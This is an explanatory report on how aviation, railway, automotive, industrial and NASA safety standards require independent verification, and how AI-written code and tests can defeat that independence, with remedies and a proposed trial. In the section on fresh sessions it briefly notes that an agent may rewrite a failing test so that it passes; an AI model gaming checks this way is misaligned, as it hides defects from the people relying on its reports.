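Each standard starts by grading the harm a failure could do. DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators recognise for aircraft software, has five levels, from E (no effect on safety) to A (catastrophic). IEC 61508, for industrial systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The European railway standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, uses the same four names and adds a lower level, Basic Integrity. ISO 26262, for cars, runs from ASIL A to ASIL D. NASA grades whole projects, mainly by cost, importance and danger.

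| Rules | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Level E has no objectives. At Level D, 5 of 26 need independence | At Level A, 33 of 71 objectives need independence |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | An independent person assesses safety | An independent organisation assesses safety |
| EN 50716 (railways) | Programmers may test their own components, but others verify and validate | Others normally test too, the validator does not report to the project manager, and an assessor from outside the project judges the result |
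| ISO 26262 (cars) | A full safety assessment is not always necessary | A safety assessment, with the strictest separation |
| NASA | No independent team, unless a senior official asks for one | A team from a separate organisation, with its own managers and budget |

The aircraft figures come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. From Level D to Level C, the number of objectives rises by 36, but only three more need independence. From Level B to Level A, the number rises by only two, but 12 more need independence. So a more dangerous failure mostly means more checks at the lower levels, while at the top it mostly means that someone other than the author has to do them.

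According to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the American aviation regulator, Level B software requires someone independent to confirm, among other things, that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the source code complies with them, and that the tests have covered the code. Level C requires nearly all the same checks, but the author may do them. A programmer who misread a boundary in Level C software could therefore be the person who checks her code against the requirement.

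The railway standard, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), focuses more on people's roles. A verifier judges whether the work of each phase meets its requirements, and a validator agrees or refuses to release the software. Nobody who wrote the requirements, the design or the code may take either role, even at Basic Integrity. From SIL 1 upwards, a programmer also can't be the tester for a component she wrote, though she may test a colleague's. From SIL 3 upwards, the validator must not report to the project manager.

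Even at SIL 4, the rule about testers lets programmers write and run tests of their own code if they document the tests fully and the verifier or validator accepts them and records why. The standard is strictest about separating the code's author from the person who decides whether the evidence is good enough.

ZVEI, a German industry association, describes a similar arrangement for cars in its *Best Practice Guideline*. Manufacturers need evidence and an accepted safety case at every Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). At the higher levels they also need an assessment, which must be more independent as the ASIL rises.

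NASA requires independent verification and validation for all Category 1 projects, which include human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion and those with significant radioactive content. Projects in the next category down, mostly those above $250 million, also need it if their payload belongs to one of the two classes with the least tolerance for risk. A project that meets these criteria but gets no money from NASA's central programme must pay for the checking itself or obtain a formal waiver.

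### Another person, another manager or another organisation

Under the aviation rules, independent verification mostly means verification by someone other than the author. According to *DAL A*, an encyclopedia article on DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, an item's author may not verify it, and the project must document the separation. The author and verifier can share a manager. A tool can sometimes replace the verifier, but the project must then qualify the tool. DO-178C updates DO-178B rather than rewriting it, so the principle very likely carried over.

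The independence rules in IEC 61508 apply to the assessor, who judges whether the whole system is safe enough, not to the tester. *Functional Safety Assessments*, by the control-system maker Yokogawa, lists the standard's three degrees of independence: an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation. For some levels the standard gives two options, and the better choice depends on the company and the system.

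An "independent organisation" need not be another company. Omron, which makes industrial automation equipment, explains that a company can use its own staff if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. A small firm, though, may have to hire outsiders to find even one independent person. Intertek (2026), which sells safety assessments, offers to act as the outside organisation for SIL 3 and above.

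NASA is stricter. Its independent team needs technical, managerial and financial independence, and it can't belong to any company associated with the developer. The checkers in the Goddard experiment would not qualify under this rule because they worked in a different part of the developers' company.

CENELEC is unusually clear about why it separates roles. Assigning the roles to different people is meant to make it less likely that they all suffer from "the same misconceptions". Having those people report to different managers is meant to keep those who judge safety free from pressure by colleagues, supervisors or commercial interests.

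Using an AI model can defeat the first purpose without breaking the rule. The standard requires a project to name the people in each role and keep evidence of their competence. Suppose the programmer and the verifier of a signalling system both ask the same model what an ambiguous requirement means and accept its wrong answer. The project still complies because two named people hold the two roles, but they share a misreading that neither might have made alone.

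### Rules without defect counts

These rules record professional judgement, not measurements of how many defects independent checkers catch, so following them does not show that a project's checkers caught more defects.

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C and often found no stated reason for an objective. The committee that wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but it agreed little about why, and even less about why an objective should start to apply at one level rather than another. It also had to stay compatible with the previous edition where possible, so some of the rules in force today reflect judgements from 1992 or earlier.

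Measuring the benefit of independent testing would have been very difficult. Rapita Systems associates Level A with a failure rate of at most one in a billion, which in aviation means per flight hour. A thousand aircraft that each flew ten hours a day would take about 270 years to reach a billion hours. Nobody can observe such a rate before release, and comparing two ways of organising the testing would take even longer. The people who wrote these standards had a lot of experience with past projects and accidents, which may be the best guide available.

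Holloway and Graydon also point out that DO-178C depends heavily on requirements that come from outside the software process. If those requirements are wrong, a team can follow the guidance perfectly and still produce software that does the wrong thing. Independent teams on spaceflight projects seem to have helped most with requirements, so a project that makes its checkers independent only after the requirements are final probably loses part of the benefit.

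### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

Airborne software projects have long used tools in place of human work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) summarises the rule that a team must qualify any tool whose output it relies on without fully checking it by hand. Qualifying a tool means showing that it works reliably for that purpose. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to do this.

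DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as a code generator. It could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, when the team also uses its results to justify cutting back some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but doesn't replace anything beyond its own check.

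For Level D software, a tool that could insert an error needs qualification level TQL-4, while the other two kinds need only TQL-5, the least demanding level. At TQL-5, the team describes what it needs the tool to do, installs it correctly and verifies that it meets those needs. TQL-4 adds detailed requirements for the tool itself, and the team must show that the tool's algorithms are accurate and that the finished tool meets the requirements.

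The difference makes sense if the errors have separate sources. A test tool can only miss a defect that someone else has already made, so two things have to go wrong. If programmers leave a wrong boundary in one component in 100, and the test tool misses one in ten of these, one component in 1,000 keeps its defect. A code generator that makes the same mistake equally often puts a wrong boundary in one component in 100 by itself, and some later check has to find it.

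If one AI model writes both the component and its tests, it falls under criterion 1 when it writes code and criterion 3 when it writes tests, or criterion 2 if the team drops a manual review because the tests pass. But if the model misreads the requirement and bases both the code and the tests on that misreading, the tests will miss nearly all its wrong boundaries instead of one in ten. Close to one component in 100 will then be faulty, about as many as with no tests.

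The criteria cover one use of a tool at a time, so they don't directly address a model that writes both the code and the tests. A cautious team would treat the two uses as a single tool that can introduce an error and then mask it, and would apply the stricter requirements to both. It could also let the model write only the code or only the tests.

Qualifying a language model at all would be hard. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors by mathematical reasoning, lists what DO-330 would require for that tool, which is much more predictable than a language model. The tool's developers would need a document stating exactly what it does and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting its faults, and strict control over which version each project uses. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities might need to be qualified again.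 Developers of a language model would struggle to write even the first document, because nobody can state in advance which requirements the model will misread.

### How the railway standard handles tools

EN 50716 makes a similar division. Its class T2 covers tools that can fail to reveal a defect, such as static analysers, which examine code without running it. Class T3 covers tools whose output can end up in the running software, such as compilers. From SIL 1 upwards, a project that uses a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool's output is right or that any failures in it will be detected. The evidence can include a record of successful use, a validation of the tool or a check on its output.

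The project can also run two diverse tools and compare their outputs, or use an independent tool that works on "different principles" to check one tool's output, such as a program that checks it against written rules. Two sessions of one AI model would hardly meet that description. Two models from different companies are harder to classify, since they are separate products but often overlook the same errors. A static analyser is clearly different from a language model, but it can't determine whether an order of exactly €100 should get a discount.

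For tools that replace manual work, the standard also has a simpler route, where the project puts the output through the same steps as if a person had produced it. For AI-written code, that means ordinary testing, verification and validation by the people in those roles. The project then doesn't have to prove anything about the model, but this works only if those people check the code as carefully as they would a colleague's, and they may have far more of it to check.

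### Regulators and standards bodies in 2025 and 2026

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, took a position close to the existing tool rules. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

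EASA does not say whether "independently" would cover a second session of the same model. The reasoning behind the rule suggests that it shouldn't, because an unqualified model would then be checking its own output. The American regulator, the FAA, also recommends treating AI "as a tool, not a human" in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. On that view, a model that reviews code is not the second person DO-178C requires, and can replace that person only as a qualified tool.

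Charrier (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk at a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical products. He works for Wind River, which makes software for embedded systems. He argued that qualification presumes predictable tools, whereas AI results are probabilistic, and asked whether anyone could estimate how often such a tool misses errors or raises false alarms. He wants a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. In discussing AI oversight generally, EASA cautions in its paper that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself.

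ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard due at the end of 2026. Much of the regulators' own work concerns AI that operates in aircraft or assists pilots and controllers, rather than AI that writes conventional code. In June, for example, EASA (2026) released a concept paper for comment that extends its guidance to advanced automation in which a human may not be present.

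The railway committee plans smaller changes. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes a draft amendment that will clarify how the standard's provisions on AI apply to support tools. The committee does not plan to add technical requirements, because it considers standards for AI in safety-critical systems too immature to build on. The rules on tool classes and separate roles would stay the same.

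Parasoft, which sells tools for checking code, reports that the committee behind MISRA, a set of coding rules common in the car industry, holds AI-written code to the same standard as human-written code. By Parasoft's account, the committee relaxes certain rules for code that older generators produce from engineering models, but not for AI-written code, because language models lack the older generators' deterministic guarantees. Parasoft says AI-written code must go through static analysis, peer review and unit testing.

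*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes automating much more. In ISO 26262 projects, AI would design the software, write the code and tests, and help with the reviews. Conventional measures such as static analysis and code coverage would check the results. These measures have the advantage of working differently from a language model, but neither compares the software with what its users need. A braking system with a misread speed limit could pass static analysis and reach full coverage even if every test expected the wrong limit.

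## Ways to restore independence and the evidence for each

If every test of a braking system expects the wrong speed limit because the requirement was misread, only a person or tool that didn't misread it the same way can expose the error. A team can bring in another person or take a cheaper step, such as having the tests written without access to the code or by a different model. Each remedy changes a different part of what the author and checker share, so good results for one are weak evidence about another.

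### Acceptance tests before the code

An acceptance test checks a feature from the customer's side. Before the web shop's programmer prompts her agent, the owner could write tests stating that an order of €99 costs €99 and an order of €100 costs €90. The agent then works until the code passes these tests, which it must not be able to edit. Because the owner writes the expected values before the code exists, they can't be copied from the code or affected by the programmer's misreading. If the programmer writes the tests herself, she will include her misreading in them.

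Direct evidence on human-written acceptance tests for AI-written code is scarce. In the closest controlled study, *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and Huo, 2026), coding agents built 20 web applications. A system called TDDev turned the requirements into acceptance tests, ran them in a browser and reported failures to the agent. With capable models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. A weaker model benefited only after the researchers gave it a stronger tester. Because software wrote the tests, the study supports testing against the requirements but can't show what human-written tests would add.

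A person can also approve tests instead of writing them. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different results, and has the user judge whether a proposed result is right. In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), the user wants the elements that two lists share, and her answers settle whether to list repeated elements more than once. The same paper describes a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a larger simulation in which up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by 46 percentage points, but an idealised user answered the questions.

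The shop's programmer is not an ideal user, because she would confirm the wrong price if TiCoder showed her an order of exactly €100. That case might never come up, because her prompt could lead every candidate to use "greater than", and they would then agree. Someone has to ask the owner what an order of exactly €100 should cost.

Acceptance tests take someone who knows the business perhaps ten minutes per rule, and such people are often busy. The tests also cover only the cases their author thinks of, which are mostly cases that should work.

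### Fresh sessions and second models

A team can have an agent write tests from the specification in a fresh session, without access to the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised fault detection from 14% to 25%. The method requires one more session. To keep the agent from opening the source files, the team can run it in a folder containing only the specification and the names and input formats of the functions to test.

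The AI session that writes the tests needs the written specification, because the programmer's prompt would pass on any misreading of it. Haeri and Ghelichi's AI tester detected every faulty program when given the full specification and none when given only the ticket. If a test fails, a person should compare it with the specification, because an agent may rewrite the test so that it passes.

One way to restore independence is to use a different model as the reviewer. Pairs of different models have generally caught more errors than two sessions of the weaker model. The fees are low. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, having Claude review GPT-5.5's programs added about $0.25 and 74 seconds per task. That came to roughly $1.40 for each additional correct program, compared with about $0.95 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs.

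Reading false alarms probably costs more than running the reviews. In Song's experiment, only 28 to 32% of the findings by Claude and GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real, unplanted defects. Severity ratings were a poor guide to which findings to read first, because the outside models rated 70% of their matching findings as major or critical and 55% of the rest.

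In the cases they read, Xiang and colleagues noticed that helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones replaced a working design. A team can guard against harmful rewrites by letting the reviewer comment but not edit, and by requiring the reviewer to quote the sentence of the specification that the code violates. However, the reviewer still sees the code and often has only the programmer's prompt to compare it with.

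### A tester who can stop a release

Hiring a separate human tester means that someone other than the developer tests the code. If she reports to someone other than the project manager, she is also independent of the project's interest in shipping. She needs the power to stop a release, because otherwise the people who want to ship make the decision. In the 2008 defect records from three software companies, developers' reports led to fixes more often than testers' reports did.

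The evidence for using separate human testers comes from spaceflight records and a few small experiments with people. The experiments with AI models don't include a separate human tester, and no study seems to compare testers who can block a release with testers who can only report problems. This remedy also takes more work than any other, at 16 to 18% of development effort for the Goddard team.

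A tester is more useful if she writes down the expected results before reading the code and can ask the customer, rather than the developers' AI model, about unclear requirements.

### Rules that hold for every input

A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every valid input, so nobody has to work out expected outputs one by one. The computer generates the inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. The rule is that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 generated lists by default. When one breaks the rule, the library looks for a smaller list that also breaks it.

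A correct rule can still miss defects. A sorting function that loses half the numbers would pass this test unless another rule required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Rules can also be wrong. The plausible rule that a bigger order never costs less fails for the web shop, because under the correct discount a €99 order costs €99 and a €100 order costs €90.

Naziri and colleagues had AI agents write property-based tests for ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65, rejected three, and not yet answered the rest. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which tools that check only for crashes can't detect.

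The rules for 78% of these tests came from the programs' documentation. Code that an agent has just written may have no documentation except its prompt, or the agent may have written documentation that repeats the code's mistake. *PBT-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by using AI-proposed bugs that contradict the documentation of 40 Python libraries. The best agent found 83% of them, and all the combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%. These figures therefore apply where the documentation is right.

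Property-based tests also raise false alarms. In an earlier evaluation, the makers of the tool that Naziri and colleagues used checked 50 of its alarms and judged 28 to be real bugs.

### Comparison with an older version

When a change isn't supposed to alter what a program does, the old version can supply the expected output for every test. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models rewrite short programs to make them simpler or faster, then ran the old and new versions on up to 2,000 generated inputs. The models, which included GPT-4o and are now old, changed the behaviour of 19 to 35% of the programs. Of the 933 rewrites that changed behaviour, 202 still passed all the existing tests.

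*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unintended differences in risky changes. A model lists ways the change could go wrong, plants those mistakes in the old version and writes tests that catch them. A test that passes on the unmodified old version but fails on the new one may have found a bug. A person has to decide whether the difference is a mistake, because most changes are supposed to alter something.

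The team at Meta filtered out likely false alarms and asked engineers about 41 of the remaining differences. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a change they had intended.

This method would not catch the web shop's pricing error. An order of exactly €100 cost €100 before the discount existed and still does, so the comparison shows no difference at the one price that is wrong.

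### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every possible input instead of a sample. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into three steps: turning the requirement into a formal specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. A program such as Lean then checks the proof. These three steps used to take highly skilled engineers a long time, but AI models can now do much of the work.

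Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, used Claude to build a file compression library with proofs in about two months and 660 sessions. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gibibyte returns the original exactly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million trial runs exposed two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover. The theorem by itself also doesn't show that the library makes files smaller, because it would hold for a program that stored every file uncompressed.

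*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested how much formal specifications help with 500 real software issues. Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 425 of the issues. AI auditors then wrote further tests and found that 134 of those patches, nearly a third, behaved differently from the correct one. Ma and colleagues report a "quarter", which is closer to the share of all 500 issues.

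The model's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85% to 95% when it received a correct formal specification, but stayed at about 85% when it had to write its own. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The agents that wrote the correct specifications could see the right patch and the hidden tests, so much of the ten-point gain may come from better knowledge of the requirements rather than from the proof.

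According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models given incorrect code may also write formal specifications that match its faulty behavior or are too weak to rule it out. Better prompting doesn't fully prevent this. The proof checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof.

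### How a misread boundary survives

Someone could correctly prove that the shop's code gives the discount to every order over €100 and to no others, even though that rule is wrong. Most checks miss this mistake because they are based on the same written rule as the code.

The mistake may be only in the programmer's prompt, or it may already be in the specification.

| Check | Wrong prompt | Wrong specification |
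|---|---|---|
| Owner's acceptance test for a €100 order | Catches it | Catches it |
| Fresh session or second model with only the prompt | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fresh session or second model with the specification | Usually catches it | Misses it |
| Separate tester with the specification | Usually catches it | Catches it only if she asks the owner |
| Property or proof based on the prompt | Misses it | Misses it |
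| Comparison with the old version | Misses it | Misses it |

Giving checkers the original specification instead of the prompt takes almost no extra effort and lets most of them catch errors in the prompt. Finding errors in the specification itself requires talking to the owner or waiting for a customer to complain.

### Measuring a team's own checking

A team can check how well its tests catch errors by planting defects in the code. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, changes one small detail in each, and runs the tests on all of them. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that fail at least one test. According to *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025), a score above 80% is typically considered good in the testing literature, and one above 90% exceptional.

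Suppose the tool makes four altered copies of the shop's discount code. One replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", one replaces it with "less than", one raises the limit from 100 to 101, and one raises the discount to 11%. The programmer's three tests catch every copy except the one with the new limit, which gives a score of 75%. Adding a test that an order of €101 costs €90.90 would raise the score to 100%. But the copy with "greater than or equal to" is the correct program. It fails the test that wrongly requires a price of €100, and that failure counts toward the score as a caught error.

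Zhao and colleagues point out that mutation testing requires tests that all pass on the current code, which excludes any test that exposes an existing defect. A mutation score is therefore more useful for judging protection against future mistakes than for finding current ones. Its value is limited even for that purpose, since test suites that Hamidi and colleagues chose for their mutation scores triggered 32% of the hard faults in AI-written programs, compared with 33 to 39% for suites chosen for coverage. Planting defects by fixed rules, as *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) does, is still sensible because the defects then don't depend on the model under test.

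A team can also use planted defects to measure reviewers. A colleague could add ten of the team's past bugs to a change, count how many the reviewer reports, and remove them all before release. The colleague could also plant a wrong boundary in a prompt to find out whether anyone compares prompts with the specification.

Capture–recapture uses real defects instead. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, and *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. Two people check the same program separately, and the team calculates:

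estimated total = found by the first × found by the second / found by both

Suppose the first checker finds 30 defects and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If her 24 are also 60% of all defects, there are 40 in total. Together they found 36, so about 4 remain.

This estimate is too low if the checkers tend to overlook the same defects. In the earlier example of a program with 100 defects and two similar readers, each reader finds 80 defects and they have 68 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 94. Together they have found 92, so about 2 defects appear to remain when there are 8.

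The estimate is further off with Song's AI reviewers. In the comparison using one review from each model, Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85. The formula estimates a total of 102, which would leave 17 to find. Song had planted 150, so 65 were left.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some defects being harder to find than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Four AI sessions cost little to run, but they can't reveal a defect that all of them are bound to miss. If two checkers find mostly different defects, that is a good reason to keep looking, but finding mostly the same ones is only weak evidence that few defects remain.

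### A web shop and an infusion pump

The web shop has one developer and one agent. For each rule about money, the owner writes one sentence and two or three examples, including the boundary case. The developer gives the agent the owner's sentence unchanged and keeps the examples in a file that the agent can't edit. A new session with another company's model then writes tests from the same sentence without seeing the code. If a test fails, the developer rereads the sentence and asks the owner about anything unclear.

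When a change should not affect prices, the developer runs last month's orders through the old and new versions. She releases one change at a time and reads the complaints every day.

If all this takes 20 minutes per rule and people's time costs €60 an hour, the shop pays €20 per rule plus a small fee for the models. The wrong boundary would have overcharged customers by about €200 before the first complaint. A full-time tester would be hard to justify, and changing a button's colour doesn't need the owner's examples. Code that handles card payments or deletes customer data can do far more damage, so the shop might pay an outside tester to test it for a few days.

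A wrong dose limit in an infusion pump could kill a patient, so the manufacturer has a clinician and a separate tester review every limit before anyone writes code. The tester has her own manager and budget, and the company can't ship without her approval. She writes her tests from the requirements before she sees the code, and she doesn't ask the developers' model to interpret the requirements. An agent may write the code and some tests, but the company doesn't count the agent's tests as evidence of safety.

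The company also pays for a formal proof that the small part of the program that enforces the limit can never request a dose above it. Industry already uses such proofs for critical components, such as a data-privacy component in an Amazon service with more than 12,000 lines of proof (Lean, 2026). The clinician has to confirm a plain-language version of the theorem, because a proof built on the wrong limit would be worthless. Property-based tests cover the rest of the dosing code.

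The company periodically plants defects, including a wrong limit, in a test copy of the pump's software and requirements. It doesn't treat a low capture–recapture estimate as a reason to release. Together, these measures might add 10 to 20% to the cost of development, which is reasonable for the dosing code. The screen's brightness setting could use a process closer to the web shop's, provided a fault there can't affect the dose or hide an alarm.

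### A trial of merged and separate testing

A direct comparison has to give every arrangement the same number of hours. A trial could recruit 72 developers and prepare 72 small features, each with a client who has written a request and can answer questions. Each developer builds three features with a coding agent, and three different developers build each feature. They spend six hours building it, and two hours of testing follow under one of three arrangements:

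- **Merged:** The developer tests her own feature in the session that produced the code.
- **Different model:** The developer tests her own feature with a fresh session of another company's model, which gets the client's request but not the code.
- **Separate person:** Another participant tests the feature with an agent of her own, and writes her first tests from the client's request before she opens the code.

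Each developer works under all three arrangements, and each feature is built under all three. The researchers assign the combinations at random. Clients answer questions in every arrangement, and the researchers record who asks each question.

Examiners who don't know which arrangement was used then look for the remaining defects, using hidden tests and the client's help. They grade each defect by the harm it could do and record whether it came from the request, the prompt or the code. They also count false alarms, and define detection as Konstantinou and colleagues do. No tester may see a fix in advance, whereas the model in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* could.

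If all three versions of a feature accept the same inputs, the researchers can run each set of tests on all of them. The results would show how often an author's tests and an outsider's tests miss the same defect, which the theory can't predict.

The number of features depends on how much the results vary. Suppose merged testing leaves four defects per feature on average, separate testing leaves three, and the difference has a standard deviation of three. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs:

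(1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1² ≈ 71 features

The trial would involve building 72 features three times each. At eight hours per build, that would take 216 working days, or about one person-year, plus the clients' and examiners' time. A small pilot could test whether a standard deviation of three is realistic.

Knowing where the remaining defects come from would help small teams decide what to do. If separate testers do better only on mistakes in the request or the prompt, a lone developer might get much of the benefit by spending the two hours with her client. If the testers also catch more coding mistakes than the different model does, a second model doesn't fully replace a second person.
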